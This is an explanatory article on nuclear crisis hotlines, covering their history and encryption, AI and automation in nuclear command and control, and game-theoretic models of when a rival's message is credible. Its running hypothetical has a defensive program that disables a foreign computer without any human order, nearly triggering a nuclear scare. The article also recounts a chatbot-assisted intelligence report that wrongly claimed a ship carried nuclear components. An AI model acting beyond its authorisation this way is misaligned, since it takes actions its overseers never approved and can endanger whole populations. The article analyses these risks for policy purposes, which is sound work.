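# Authenticated communication lines in nuclear crises involving AI and automation

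## Crisis lines, nuclear command and where machines enter

A crisis line, or hotline, is a direct, standing communication link that rival governments or militaries keep for emergencies. Washington and Moscow agreed on the first one between nuclear powers in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and other nuclear-armed states have since set up their own. A leader or commander can use such a line to explain an event, ask about one, or propose a halt before either side acts on a mistake. Militaries now use software for part of the work of detecting and responding to attacks, so an automated system may be the source of the mistake.

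In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, have warships facing each other in disputed water. A defensive program on A's military network detects an intrusion, traces it to a computer abroad and disables that computer without a human order. The computer also relays data from B's radars to B's missile-warning centre, where software classifies the sudden loss of data as an attack on the nuclear command network, which a state might carry out just before launching missiles. A's leader receives a report of routine network defence while B's leader receives a report of an attack, and they have minutes to learn which is right.

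AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Jiang warned that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened.

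Suppose A's leader now sends B a message saying that a program did this, nobody ordered it, and A has switched it off. B needs to authenticate the message, which means proving that it came from A's leader and that nobody altered it on the way. B must also judge the message's credibility, meaning how far to believe it. Good encryption helps with authentication but not credibility, because an attacker who wanted B not to respond would send the same message.

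### Three kinds of line, and who answers

Lines between heads of government are the oldest kind. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow joined teleprinters, not the red telephone popularly pictured on the president's desk. The two governments chose text because a telephone would have made leaders depend on hurried translation, while a printed message gave them time to read it carefully. A message took a few minutes to send, and the receiving side then decoded and translated it. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* places the American terminal in the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, so duty staff answer the line and the leader reads their translation a little later. Paris agreed on a link with Moscow in 1966 and London did so in 1967. China opened lines to Moscow and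 Washington in 1998.

Military lines connect defence ministers, chiefs of staff or commanders of operations. India and Pakistan have one between their directors of military operations, and South Korea and China set up lines between their navies and air forces in 2008. The person who answers may be closer to the event than any president, but also needs permission to speak. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne quotes on the US-China military line, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, was more positive in July 2026, when he called communication between the two militaries "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Both claims can be true, because Smith was describing contact during a fairly calm summer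 and Freeman was discussing the first hours of a crisis.

A notification centre handles formal, mostly routine traffic. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow opened in 1988. Their staff work day and night to exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, such as warnings of missile tests. The State Department runs the American centre and the Ministry of Defence runs the Russian one. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that people at both ends test the line every two hours. The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, when the military link in the Pentagon was down, the State Department's centre told Moscow that US forces had moved to a higher state of alert and that this was not directed at Russia.

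The U.S. arms control center's line to Moscow now carries fewer messages. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) found that Moscow had been sending more than 1,000 messages a year, nearly all of them under the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. After Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, officials expected the remaining traffic to be less than a tenth of the 2019 volume. The treaty expired in February 2026, but Russian officials say they remain committed to launch notifications and crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In a crisis, the two-hourly test of the line may matter more than the lost treaty messages, because it keeps trained people at both ends who expect the other side to write.

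Coverage is patchy elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, a design for a new crisis network, notes that some nuclear-armed states have no direct leader or military line to some of the others, and that no line joins several of them at once. The United States has proposed nuclear crisis communication among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but there is no consensus yet. Another idea is the incident channel, a crisis line reserved for one class of event, such as a serious malfunction of an AI system. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

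### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people and systems that warn of attack, support the decision and carry orders to a country's own nuclear forces. Crisis lines connect rival governments, but they can share a building with NC3. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reports that the Pentagon command centre that houses the Washington end of the hotline is also the main hub from which officers support the president in monitoring nuclear forces. It describes more than 250 NC3 components, which successive governments added piece by piece over decades, and a rule that governs them all: the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, and must never launch without one.

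More is publicly known about the American chain than any other. In rough outline, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile in flight. The warning system compares the two sources. The military calls this "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The sources are independent and rely on different physical principles, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not also appear in the other.

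If the data point to an attack, an emergency conference links the president to the defense secretary, the country's most senior military officer and several commanders, who describe the threat and the president's options. The president may choose a prepared plan from the satchel that a military aide always carries nearby. To give the order, he proves his identity with codes from a card. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, which passes it to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers. Neither the generals nor Congress can overrule it.

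If the president wants to fire back before the warheads land, all of this has to happen while the missiles are in flight. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, a long-range missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half as long. Detecting the attack, assessing it and sending the order would use up much of that time. Some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The brief gives no separate figure for a submarine attack, but the president would presumably have even less time, since the same procedures would have to fit into about half the flight time.

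The deadline applies only if the president insists on launching before an attack lands. Bombers can leave their bases early, and missile submarines might well survive an attack on the homeland. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US policy allows the president to "ride out" a strike and respond with the remaining forces, though the losses would be catastrophic if the warning was real. Critics of prompt launch think that simply having the option could lead to war over a false alarm. Its defenders reply that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

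The dispute matters for crisis lines because ten minutes would allow only one written question and one reply, and only if the translators were quick and the other leader was awake. A leader who is willing to wait, or who faces trouble short of a missile launch, has time for a real exchange. B faces that lesser kind of trouble, since it has lost data from its radars but no missiles are in the air.

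### Where automation and AI sit

Computers have been part of this chain since the 1950s, when an American network called SAGE linked radars to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Much of what followed was rule-based automation, in which programs follow if/then instructions written by people. A machine-learning program instead derives its behaviour from data, so it can do things its designers did not anticipate. Writers on nuclear command use "AI" for both, which explains some of the apparent disagreement about how much AI is already in use there.

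The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that parts of the American NC3 system already use AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. A few months later, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the workshop's main example from early warning was a rule-based program that merges data from several command centres. But the federation's paper also mentions years of "narrow AI" use inside NC3, which is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's statement. Dumbacher falls somewhere between them, saying that most current upgrades replace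 analogue equipment with digital, and that the likely exceptions are planning, the merging of intelligence data, and early warning.

Early warning is a natural use for machine learning, which can detect anomalies in sensor data and identify military hardware in satellite images. But good training data are hard to produce, as Dumbacher says, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack.

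Decision support covers tools that analyse a situation or propose options to a commander. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop rated it, along with planning and targeting, as riskier than maintenance or the merging of warning data. Its advocates hope it will give leaders more time, but some participants feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions. Others raised automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2025, participants knew of no agreed US guidance for judging which uses to permit.

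A's trouble began in cyber defence, where there is an obvious case for letting software act without waiting for an officer, because an intrusion may do its damage in seconds. The same is true of some weapons and vehicles in the field. Cortino and Murphy recount that the United States observed, in its 2024 submission to a UN report on autonomous weapons, that many platforms in common use already involve minimal human interaction. When an uncrewed boat or aircraft is near a rival's fleet, nobody aboard can explain over the radio what it is doing.

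Shanahan worries more about systems next to NC3 than about anything inside it. An intelligence summary that a chatbot helped write can shape what a leader believes about a crisis, and the leader may not know a machine was involved. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report of such a case from spring 2026. An analyst with US special operations forces used a chatbot to process information on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the resulting report, the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The account is second-hand and rests on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is accurate, a crisis line would have helped only if someone in Washington had doubted the report enough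 to ask Beijing about the ship.

These uses automate steps in the chain leading to a launch, but none amounts to delegated launch authority, which would let a machine decide to fire. The 2025 defence act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, and the Trump administration reaffirmed this in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, and China endorsed human control in a joint statement with the United States in 2024.

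Such assurances cover the last step but hardly address the warning that a human decision-maker receives. A rival also cannot easily check them. Participants in the federation's workshop thought that states might assume an adversary had wired its launchers to its early-warning system, whether or not it had.

### How a crisis grows, and how it stops

Accidental escalation happens when an event that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised act, intensifies a conflict, as when A's program disables B's relay computer. Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act affects the rival in a way the actor did not foresee. For example, a commander might jam a satellite to disrupt an enemy's conventional forces without knowing that it also carries the enemy's nuclear warnings. Such a case is plausible because newer systems increasingly combine nuclear and conventional communications.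 The difference matters when a state has to explain itself to its rival afterwards. Saying that it did not act on purpose is simpler than saying that it did but did not mean what the rival thinks, and may also be easier to believe.

The commander responsible for the jamming may also have crossed a redline, an act that would provoke a much stronger response from a state, whether or not the state has declared it. US defence officials have signalled one such redline by warning that an attack on American NC3 would be highly escalatory, the Congressional Research Service reports.

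Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other is about to. Shanahan gives an example of how AI could weaken it. Submarines protect a state's ability to retaliate because nobody can find them. If an adversary's software could locate them reliably, the state might feel pressure to fire before losing them. Reassurance over a hotline would not restore their concealment.

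An off-ramp is a step that lets both sides stop or reverse escalation on terms each can accept. State A might keep its program switched off while State B restores the relay, with both fleets holding their positions until noon and neither government admitting fault. A crisis line could carry that offer in time, but it might not change what B does, because B's leader would still see an attack on the warning screen and the offer would come from the state that may have carried it out.

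## What theory says a message can settle between rivals

State B's leader has a message from the state that may have attacked. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has dealt with such situations since the 1950s. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much of the early work, was also the first to suggest a direct link between Washington and Moscow, in 1958, according to *Call me maybe*, a review of crisis lines by Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists.

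### Fear that feeds on itself

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asks whether fear can build up between two people who calculate carefully, even when neither wants to fight. In its example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would like to leave and the man would like to let him. But the burglar may think that the man is about to shoot, and the man may think that the burglar thinks so, and each layer of suspicion gives both another reason to fire first.

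To find out, he set up a small game, which also appears in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and if both attack at once they each get 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking without good reason, through madness or a blunder, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20% for each, holding back is worth 0.64, which is the 0.8 × 0.8 chance that neither side attacks without good reason, because the possible gain and loss from a one-sided attack cancel out. Attacking is worth only 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 80% for each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance for each side passes 50%.

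The gradual build-up in the burglar story never occurs in this game. Below 50%, each side can work out that the other has no reason to strike first, so further layers of suspicion add nothing. Schelling noted in a footnote that two such players could informally agree not to shoot if they could talk and check that they understood each other, and that neither would gain by cheating. But he assumed that both already knew the basic odds. Those odds are hard to learn over a hotline, because a state planning to attack would also say it had no such plan.

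Fear does build up in a later version of the game, in which each side depends on an imperfect warning system. A system that misses fewer bombers will mistake more seagulls for bombers. If B grows more worried about an attack, it sensibly accepts weaker evidence of one, which makes it more likely to retaliate after a false alarm. That puts A in more danger, so A does the same. War becomes more likely even though neither side has decided to start one. Both would be better off if their systems required stronger evidence, but Schelling saw that they would struggle to enforce an agreement to do this. A's inspectors could count B's radars, but they couldn't see how long B's officers would wait to be sure.

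### What Schelling wanted a line for

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling objected to the phrase "accidental war". "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." An accident can prompt a decision, but there may be time to influence that decision before it is made. One side might tell the other that an accident has happened, ask it to take no action until the situation is clearer, and make clear that it isn't treating the accident as an attack. The other side may then react with less alarm than if it had to guess.

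Words alone might sometimes be enough. Schelling imagined a nuclear weapon going off by accident on a Soviet base. Moscow could help both sides by quickly telling Washington that it knew this was an accident and did not blame the United States. Washington could believe this because Moscow would be describing how it interpreted its own loss, and would have little to gain by pretending to be calm. A's message to B is much harder to believe because B is the side that suffered the damage.

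Schelling thought that in most cases like A's, telling the truth would not be enough. A state would have to prove where its forces were and what they could do. He took up a scenario from the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in which each side's bombers take off on a false alarm, meet over the Arctic and take each other for a real attack. To turn both fleets around, the governments would first need a withdrawal plan that gave neither side an advantage on the way home, and each would need to see that the other was complying. An honest state would want to be watched, and might fly its aircraft where the rival's radar could detect them.

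After a scare, both sides may be on high alert, and whichever relaxes first is exposed for a while. Schelling called the solution "synchronized relaxation" and wanted facilities for negotiating it quickly. He also wanted governments to work out in advance what schedule they could accept, since they would have little time to do so in a crisis.

Communication can also help keep a war limited, because both sides have to understand where the limits are. The Stanley Center (2020) notes that after the Cuban missile crisis, policymakers mostly wanted better communication to keep a crisis from becoming a war, while strategists also wanted it to keep a war limited. In passages from *Arms and Influence* quoted in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026), Schelling calls communication between enemies the most urgent kind and finds it odd that anyone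 thinks enemies at war have nothing legitimate to discuss.

Enemies can sometimes settle on a limit without talking. Schelling gave people a map and asked each to draw a boundary that an unseen opponent would also draw, with a clash if the two lines didn't match. On each side, 14 people (more than half) drew the line along the river. The people who ignored the river drew a total of 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings would have matched. The river worked because it was the one feature everybody could expect everybody else to notice.

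National borders serve as limits in war for much the same reason. But an unknown redline often has no such obvious marker. A could not have told from the relay computer it disabled that B's missile warning ran through it. If B would treat interference with that computer as a step towards nuclear war, A is unlikely to guess this, so B would have to say so, though whether A should believe B is a separate problem.

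### Why a rival's word may carry no information

War harms both sides, so two states that understood each other should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth an average of 30 to each side (50 minus 20), so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and asked why leaders would ever fail to reach one.

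Part of his answer is that each state has private information about its strength and its resolve (how much it would endure to get its way), and a reason to misstate it. Suppose A would lose only 5 in a war instead of 20. War is now worth 45 to A, so A can hold out for more than 45, and it would like B to know that. But an A that would lose 20 would also like B to believe it would lose only 5. Both kinds of A therefore make the same claim, and B learns nothing from it. A better connection doesn't help, because it doesn't change A's reason to misstate its losses.

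The same thing happens when B tries to declare its redline. B might really launch a large strike in response to any interference with its warning data. But B would benefit from making the same threat about every computer it owns, since A might then leave all of them alone. A therefore has reason to discount all of these threats, including the one B would carry out.

Fearon's other mechanism is the commitment problem. Two states might agree on a deal today while both can see that one of them will later be strong enough to break it. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to a state that is close to building an AI far more capable than people, and considers commitment problems a bigger cause of pre-emptive war than private information. The leading state could promise over a hotline not to exploit its advantage, and the rival could believe the promise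 was sincere but still fear what the leader would do once it no longer needed to keep its word.

### When cheap talk still helps

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Most of what leaders say on a crisis line is cheap talk. In several models developed after Fearon's argument, such talk works under certain conditions, although his argument might suggest that it is useless.

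*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that must decide simultaneously whether to buy new weapons. Nearly every kind of state would most like neither side to buy, but would buy if it expected the other to. A very small share would buy no matter what. Neither state knows which kind the other is.

Under some conditions, that small share makes an arms race certain. A state that is almost indifferent about buying weapons will buy in case it faces one of the hard cases. A slightly calmer state then has to worry about both the hard cases and the almost indifferent states, so it buys too, which gives a still calmer state a reason to buy. Fear spreads this way because each state's willingness to arm is private. It did not spread in Schelling's first game, because both players knew the odds of an unreasonable attack and otherwise wanted the same thing.

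Suppose the two states can first exchange messages that take no resources to send. If the hard cases are rare enough, the model has an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own) where the chance of an arms race is close to zero. Talk can help because most states in the model want to avoid an arms race and lack only confidence that the other side does too. But the model doesn't guarantee this result, because it always has another equilibrium in which both sides ignore what they hear and so have no reason to speak carefully.

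Talk about the redline should therefore work best where A has no wish to cross it. If A wants to stay clear of B's nuclear warning system and only needs to know which computers belong to it, an honest answer helps both states. B would still be tempted to name a few extra computers, but A loses little by avoiding those too. If A instead wants to know how much it can do without being punished, the two states face Fearon's problem again.

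*The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) models states that meet in repeated disputes, where a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while. States therefore have a reason to save their threats for issues they care about, which makes the threats informative. If B has named five redlines in the past and let A cross four of them without responding, A will probably not take the sixth seriously. But this incentive seems weakest where it matters most, because a leader who expects a nuclear war within the hour has little reason to protect the country's reputation for honesty in future disputes.

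The reaction to a message can also hurt the sender, even if sending it does no harm in itself. In Trager's (2010) *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can give in, stand firm, find new allies, build up its forces or strike first. A state that bluffs may therefore provoke a harmful reaction for nothing, and this risk lets a mere statement change what the other side believes. The possible reactions also give a determined state a reason to keep quiet. If B announces that it would fight over the relay computer, A learns that the computer is valuable and may prepare more thoroughly to attack it. Some redlines may be unknown for this reason, and a hotline won't make a state disclose a redline it prefers to hide.

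A state can learn more from a rival by asking about two issues at once. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager starts from the premise that costless threats between bitter adversaries sometimes can't change what either believes. But when they dispute more than one issue, talk can show which matters more. Suppose A asks B only about the relay computer. B will call it vital whether or not it is. If A instead asks B to choose between the computer and a naval patrol zone, B has to play down one to play up the other. B would lose protection on the issue it cares about more if it exaggerated the other, so A can learn something from the choice. Of the models here, this one is the most practical for a state that wants to find a rival's redline before crossing it.

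### Whether to say it in private

A crisis line is private, at least at first, and one long-standing view holds that this makes a threat sent over it less credible than one made in a speech. A leader who backs down from a public threat may face political consequences at home, which political scientists call audience costs. Private threats avoid these consequences because the leader can back down without the public noticing.

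But the receiver's leader also answers to voters and generals, so a public warning may be harder to obey, even if it is easier to believe. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models two sides that each have a domestic audience, and finds that a private threat of limited credibility can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one. Giving way is easier when nobody else has heard the demand. If B tells A privately to stay away from its relay computers, A can quietly change its program's instructions. If B says the same on television, A's leader may have to explain why a foreign government is dictating A's network defence.

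In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min applied statistical learning to about 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to see what changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. According to a summary on PoliSciData, military and other material actions mattered more than words of any kind, and private messages mattered more than public statements. Katagiri and Min favour the explanation that public statements are noisy. Governments make many of them, for many audiences, so a rival has difficulty picking out the ones meant for it, while a private message is more precise.

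*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 American citizens, provides contrary evidence. Both public and private threats made people think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats did so slightly more. I expect people who judge a short description to miss the noise, because the researchers have already picked out the threat for them. The Berlin documents are better evidence for a crisis line because they record officials at work in a real crisis, though they come from a single rivalry that ended more than thirty years ago.

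Min warns that when talks begin at the top, before lower officials have settled anything, they are less likely to stay private, and leaders are then more likely to posture. That would favour a line between duty officers for a first explanation, provided they are allowed to give one.

### Two generals and a lost message

So far the difficulty has been whether B should believe A. Even honest states face another difficulty if they need to act together over a link that sometimes loses messages.

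The problem is usually explained with two generals camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will be destroyed if he attacks alone. The first general sends a messenger to propose attacking at dawn, but the enemy might capture the messenger, so he won't attack until he hears that the message arrived. The second general sends back a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it arrived, and he won't attack until he hears that it did. Every confirmation needs another one, so the generals can never both be sure that the other will attack.

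They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the story into the "electronic mail game" and showed how much damage a lack of common knowledge can do.

His game also fits a mutual stand-down. Suppose that A and B are both on high alert because of A's faulty program, and only A can see whether its engineers have fixed it. B initially thinks they probably haven't. If the program is fixed and both sides stand down, each gains 1. A side that stands down alone loses 2, and a side that stays on alert gets 0. Neither side should stand down if the program is still faulty. Once it is fixed, A's computer automatically sends a message, B's automatically acknowledges it, A's acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message has a one in a hundred chance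 of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each leader sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

1. If the program is still running, A's computer sends nothing and A stays on alert.
2. Suppose B has received nothing. Perhaps A sent a message and the link lost it, but it is far more likely that A sent nothing. B stays on alert.
3. Suppose A has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either the link lost A's message, which has a 1% chance, or it delivered the message and lost B's acknowledgement, which has a 0.99% chance. So A puts the chance that B heard nothing at 50.25%, and by step 2 a B that heard nothing stays on alert. Even if B would stand down in the other case, standing down is worth 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2 to A, or about −0.51. A stays on alert.
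4. Suppose B has sent one acknowledgement and heard no more. By the same arithmetic, it is slightly more likely than not that A is in the position of step 3, so B stays on alert too.

The argument repeats for any number of messages. After fifty acknowledgements, both leaders know that the program is fixed, and each knows that the other knows, but in theory both still stay on alert. Making the link more reliable doesn't help, because the figure in step 3 is still just above 50% even if only one message in a million is lost.

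There are several reasons to doubt that leaders using a crisis line would behave this way. The economist Tomasz Strzalecki treats the game as a leading example of how people do not carry such reasoning to its logical end. The result also depends on the endless automatic acknowledgements. Suppose the two states agree beforehand that A will send one message and then stand down, and that B will stand down if the message arrives. A's plan is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2, or 0.97. It works 99 times in 100, and the states do better with one message than with fifty, but A has to accept being exposed the other time.

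Other changes to the rules also help. *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* adds a mediator who informs both sides in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. The acceptable failure rate depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. The paper concludes that designers should worry more about the communication protocol than about the number of layers of knowledge. *Faulty Communication* is less encouraging, because it finds that Rubinstein's result survives more realistic message timing and the addition of more players.

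The problem also affects only some of what leaders do on a crisis line. A's explanation can inform B even if A never learns that it arrived. Nor does a state need common knowledge to halt if halting alone is safe. The danger lies in steps that help both states if taken together but harm a state that takes them alone, such as a stand-down from high alert. Two states can make such steps safer by breaking them into small stages, so that moving alone carries little risk, and by watching each other's forces instead of waiting for another acknowledgement. This is close to what Schelling wanted for his synchronized relaxation.

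### How far one message should move a belief

This example uses hypothetical numbers. A strike has hit B, and B thinks an accident and a deliberate attack by A are equally likely. B then receives the message "accident". Suppose a state that struck by accident sends this message 90% of the time, and a deliberate attacker sends it 50% of the time to delay the response.

Imagine 200 such strikes, 100 accidents and 100 attacks. B would receive 90 messages after the accidents and 50 after the attacks, so when a message arrives, the chance that it follows an accident is 90 in 140, or 64%. Although B has proof that A sent the message, its belief that the strike was an accident rises by only 14 percentage points, from 50%, because the message is nearly as useful to a liar as to an honest sender.

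Now suppose that the message must come with a visible stand-down, such as bombers parked in the open without their crews. An honest A would still do this 90% of the time. An attacker would have to give up the forces it needs for its next strike, so only 10% of attackers would do it. B now receives 90 honest messages and 10 dishonest ones, and its belief that A is honest rises to 90%.

A step like this is a costly signal, one that a bluffing sender would lose too much by imitating. Most research on such signals is about showing resolve. For example, Slantchev (2004) points out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning, which makes a threat more believable. B instead needs evidence that A does not mean to fight. A stand-down can supply this because it makes a further attack harder.

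Finally, suppose there is an even chance that a forger controls the line and, when in control, always sends the message with whatever evidence of a stand-down B expects. Of the 100 accidents, 95 now produce a message (50 from the forger and 45 from A). Of the 100 attacks, 75 produce a message if a plain one is enough, and 55 do if it must include evidence of a stand-down.

| What B receives | B's belief in an accident, authentic line | B's belief in an accident, possible forger |
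|---|---|---|
| "Accident" | 64% | 56% |
| "Accident", with a stand-down | 90% | 63% |

Authentication adds 8 percentage points for the plain message and 27 for the message with a stand-down. It helps most when the message is hard for a liar to send, because a forger can send the same message without doing what made it believable. If A can offer only words, even a perfectly secure line will help B only a little.

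The last figure assumes that the evidence of the stand-down reaches B over the same line, as photographs or sensor data might. If B can watch A's bombers with its own satellites, the forger can do much less. B would then need the line mainly to learn where and when to look.

The effect of a message also depends on what B already believes. If B's warning screen has convinced it that the chance of an attack is 90%, the plain message raises its belief in an accident from 10% to 17%, and the message with a stand-down raises it to 50%. A crisis line is therefore least persuasive when the warning system gives the highest probability of an attack, whether or not that estimate is right.

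B can also learn from A's silence. If B starts out thinking an accident and an attack are equally likely, and the line works, hearing nothing should lower its belief in an accident to 17%, because honest states usually send a message and attackers often don't. This holds only if A's officials are free to speak quickly. If they would say nothing for two days whether it was an accident or an attack, B learns nothing from their silence in that time, but may still mistake it for evidence of an attack.

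### Bluffing and boldness

A sceptic might object that a crisis line helps liars. Schelling gave an example from the time of Xenophon, when the Greek army leaving Persia distrusted the Persian army escorting it. The Greek commander asked for a meeting to ease the distrust and argued sensibly that fear leads people to strike first. The Persians used the meeting to kill the Greek leaders. Schelling commented, as Isegoria quotes him, that the Greeks were apparently wrong to think that the only way to take the danger out of distrust was to replace it with trust.

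A crisis line doesn't require that kind of trust. In the example above, B knew that half of all attackers would lie and still learned something from the message. Lying does harm when B misjudges how easy it is to lie. If B had never considered a forger, it would put its belief at 90% after the stand-down message, when the right figure is 63%, and might lower its guard as a result. The bluffing objection is therefore an argument for knowing the line's weaknesses. There is also a little evidence on what governments send. Founders Pledge sorted the hotline messages that Washington and Moscow exchanged during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, and counted about 86% as crisis management and 5% as threats. These figures cover a single crisis, and a threat can be useful if the other side learns from it where a redline is.

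The objection that communication lines could make leaders bolder is harder to answer. Leaders who believe they can always talk their way out of a crisis may take more risks that could start one. They might send ships closer to a rival's coast, or let a program act without a human order, because they expect to be able to explain afterwards. People have the same worry about insurance, and the models above don't rule it out.

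Schelling's own account of brinkmanship offers a partial reply. He argued that a state in a crisis can put pressure on its rival because events might get out of hand in spite of both governments. If a crisis line makes that less likely, each dangerous step becomes safer to take but also puts less pressure on the other side, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. How boldly leaders act also depends on their confidence that the line will work. A leader who knows that the other side may not answer, or may not believe the message, has much less reason to count on it.

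## How a crisis line is authenticated and how it can fail

A's message about the relay computer has reached B's capital. B's officials have five questions to answer before their leader relies on it:

1. Did the message come over the crisis line, or over something that only looks like it?
2. Did anyone change it on the way?
3. Is the sender the person he claims to be?
4. Can that person speak for A?
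5. Is the message true?

Suppose states A and B share a secret key, a string of random numbers that nobody else has. B can then use cryptography to check where a message came from and whether anyone changed it, because an outsider without the key has almost no chance of producing a message that fits it. A can limit who has access to the key, which helps establish the sender's identity, but B still can't verify who is typing. The sender's authority depends on law and politics. During a coup, A's defence minister might have the right terminal and key but no right to promise anything. Cryptography also can't show whether a message is true, since the key works equally well for false messages.

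### A line between governments that distrusted each other

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on the Electrospaces blog. The teleprinters the two governments installed the following year handled 66 words a minute, so the same message would have taken about 45 minutes to transmit.

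Both governments wanted encryption, but neither wanted to show the other its own cipher machines. They chose a Norwegian model, the ETCRRM II, which anyone could buy for about $1,000. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* describes the manufacturer as neutral, although it belonged to an American company and NATO forces already used the machine. The Soviet Union could accept the machine because the system's security depended on the keys.

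A teleprinter of that time recorded each character as a row of five positions on a paper tape, each either punched (1) or blank (0). The key was a second tape with holes punched at random. The cipher machine compared the two tapes and sent a 0 where they matched and a 1 where they differed. If the character was 10110 and the key was 01101, the machine sent 11011. At the other end, an identical machine compared 11011 with a copy of the key and recovered 10110. An eavesdropper who saw 11011 learned nothing about the character, because any character could have produced it under some key and every key was equally likely. Operators destroyed each stretch of key tape after one use, so engineers call this a one-time tape.

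In their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the US and Soviet governments agreed that each would prepare the keys for its own messages and have them delivered to the other's terminal. American couriers took Washington's key tapes to the US embassy in Moscow, whose staff passed them to the Soviet operators, and Soviet couriers did the same in Washington. According to Crypto Museum, Moscow had insisted on making its own keys. The arrangement required little trust because each side would read the other's messages anyway, so the keys only had to keep third parties out.

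*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* and the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* record several changes to the link since then.

| In service from | Route | Terminals | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki; radio backup through Tangier | Teleprinters | One-time paper tape |
| 1978 | Two satellite circuits; cable backup | Teleprinters | One-time paper tape |
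| 1986 | Two satellite circuits and cable | Fax machines, with teleprinters until 1988 | Random data on floppy disks |
| 2008 | Two satellite links and fibre-optic cable | E-mail, with chat for the operators | Not publicly known |

Washington provided one satellite circuit through the commercial Intelsat system and Moscow provided the other through its Molniya satellites, so neither government could end the connection by withdrawing the circuit it provided. The 1971 *Annex to the Agreement* also allowed each country to have several terminals but to connect only one location at a time. This reduces the risk that two offices in the same capital will send conflicting messages.

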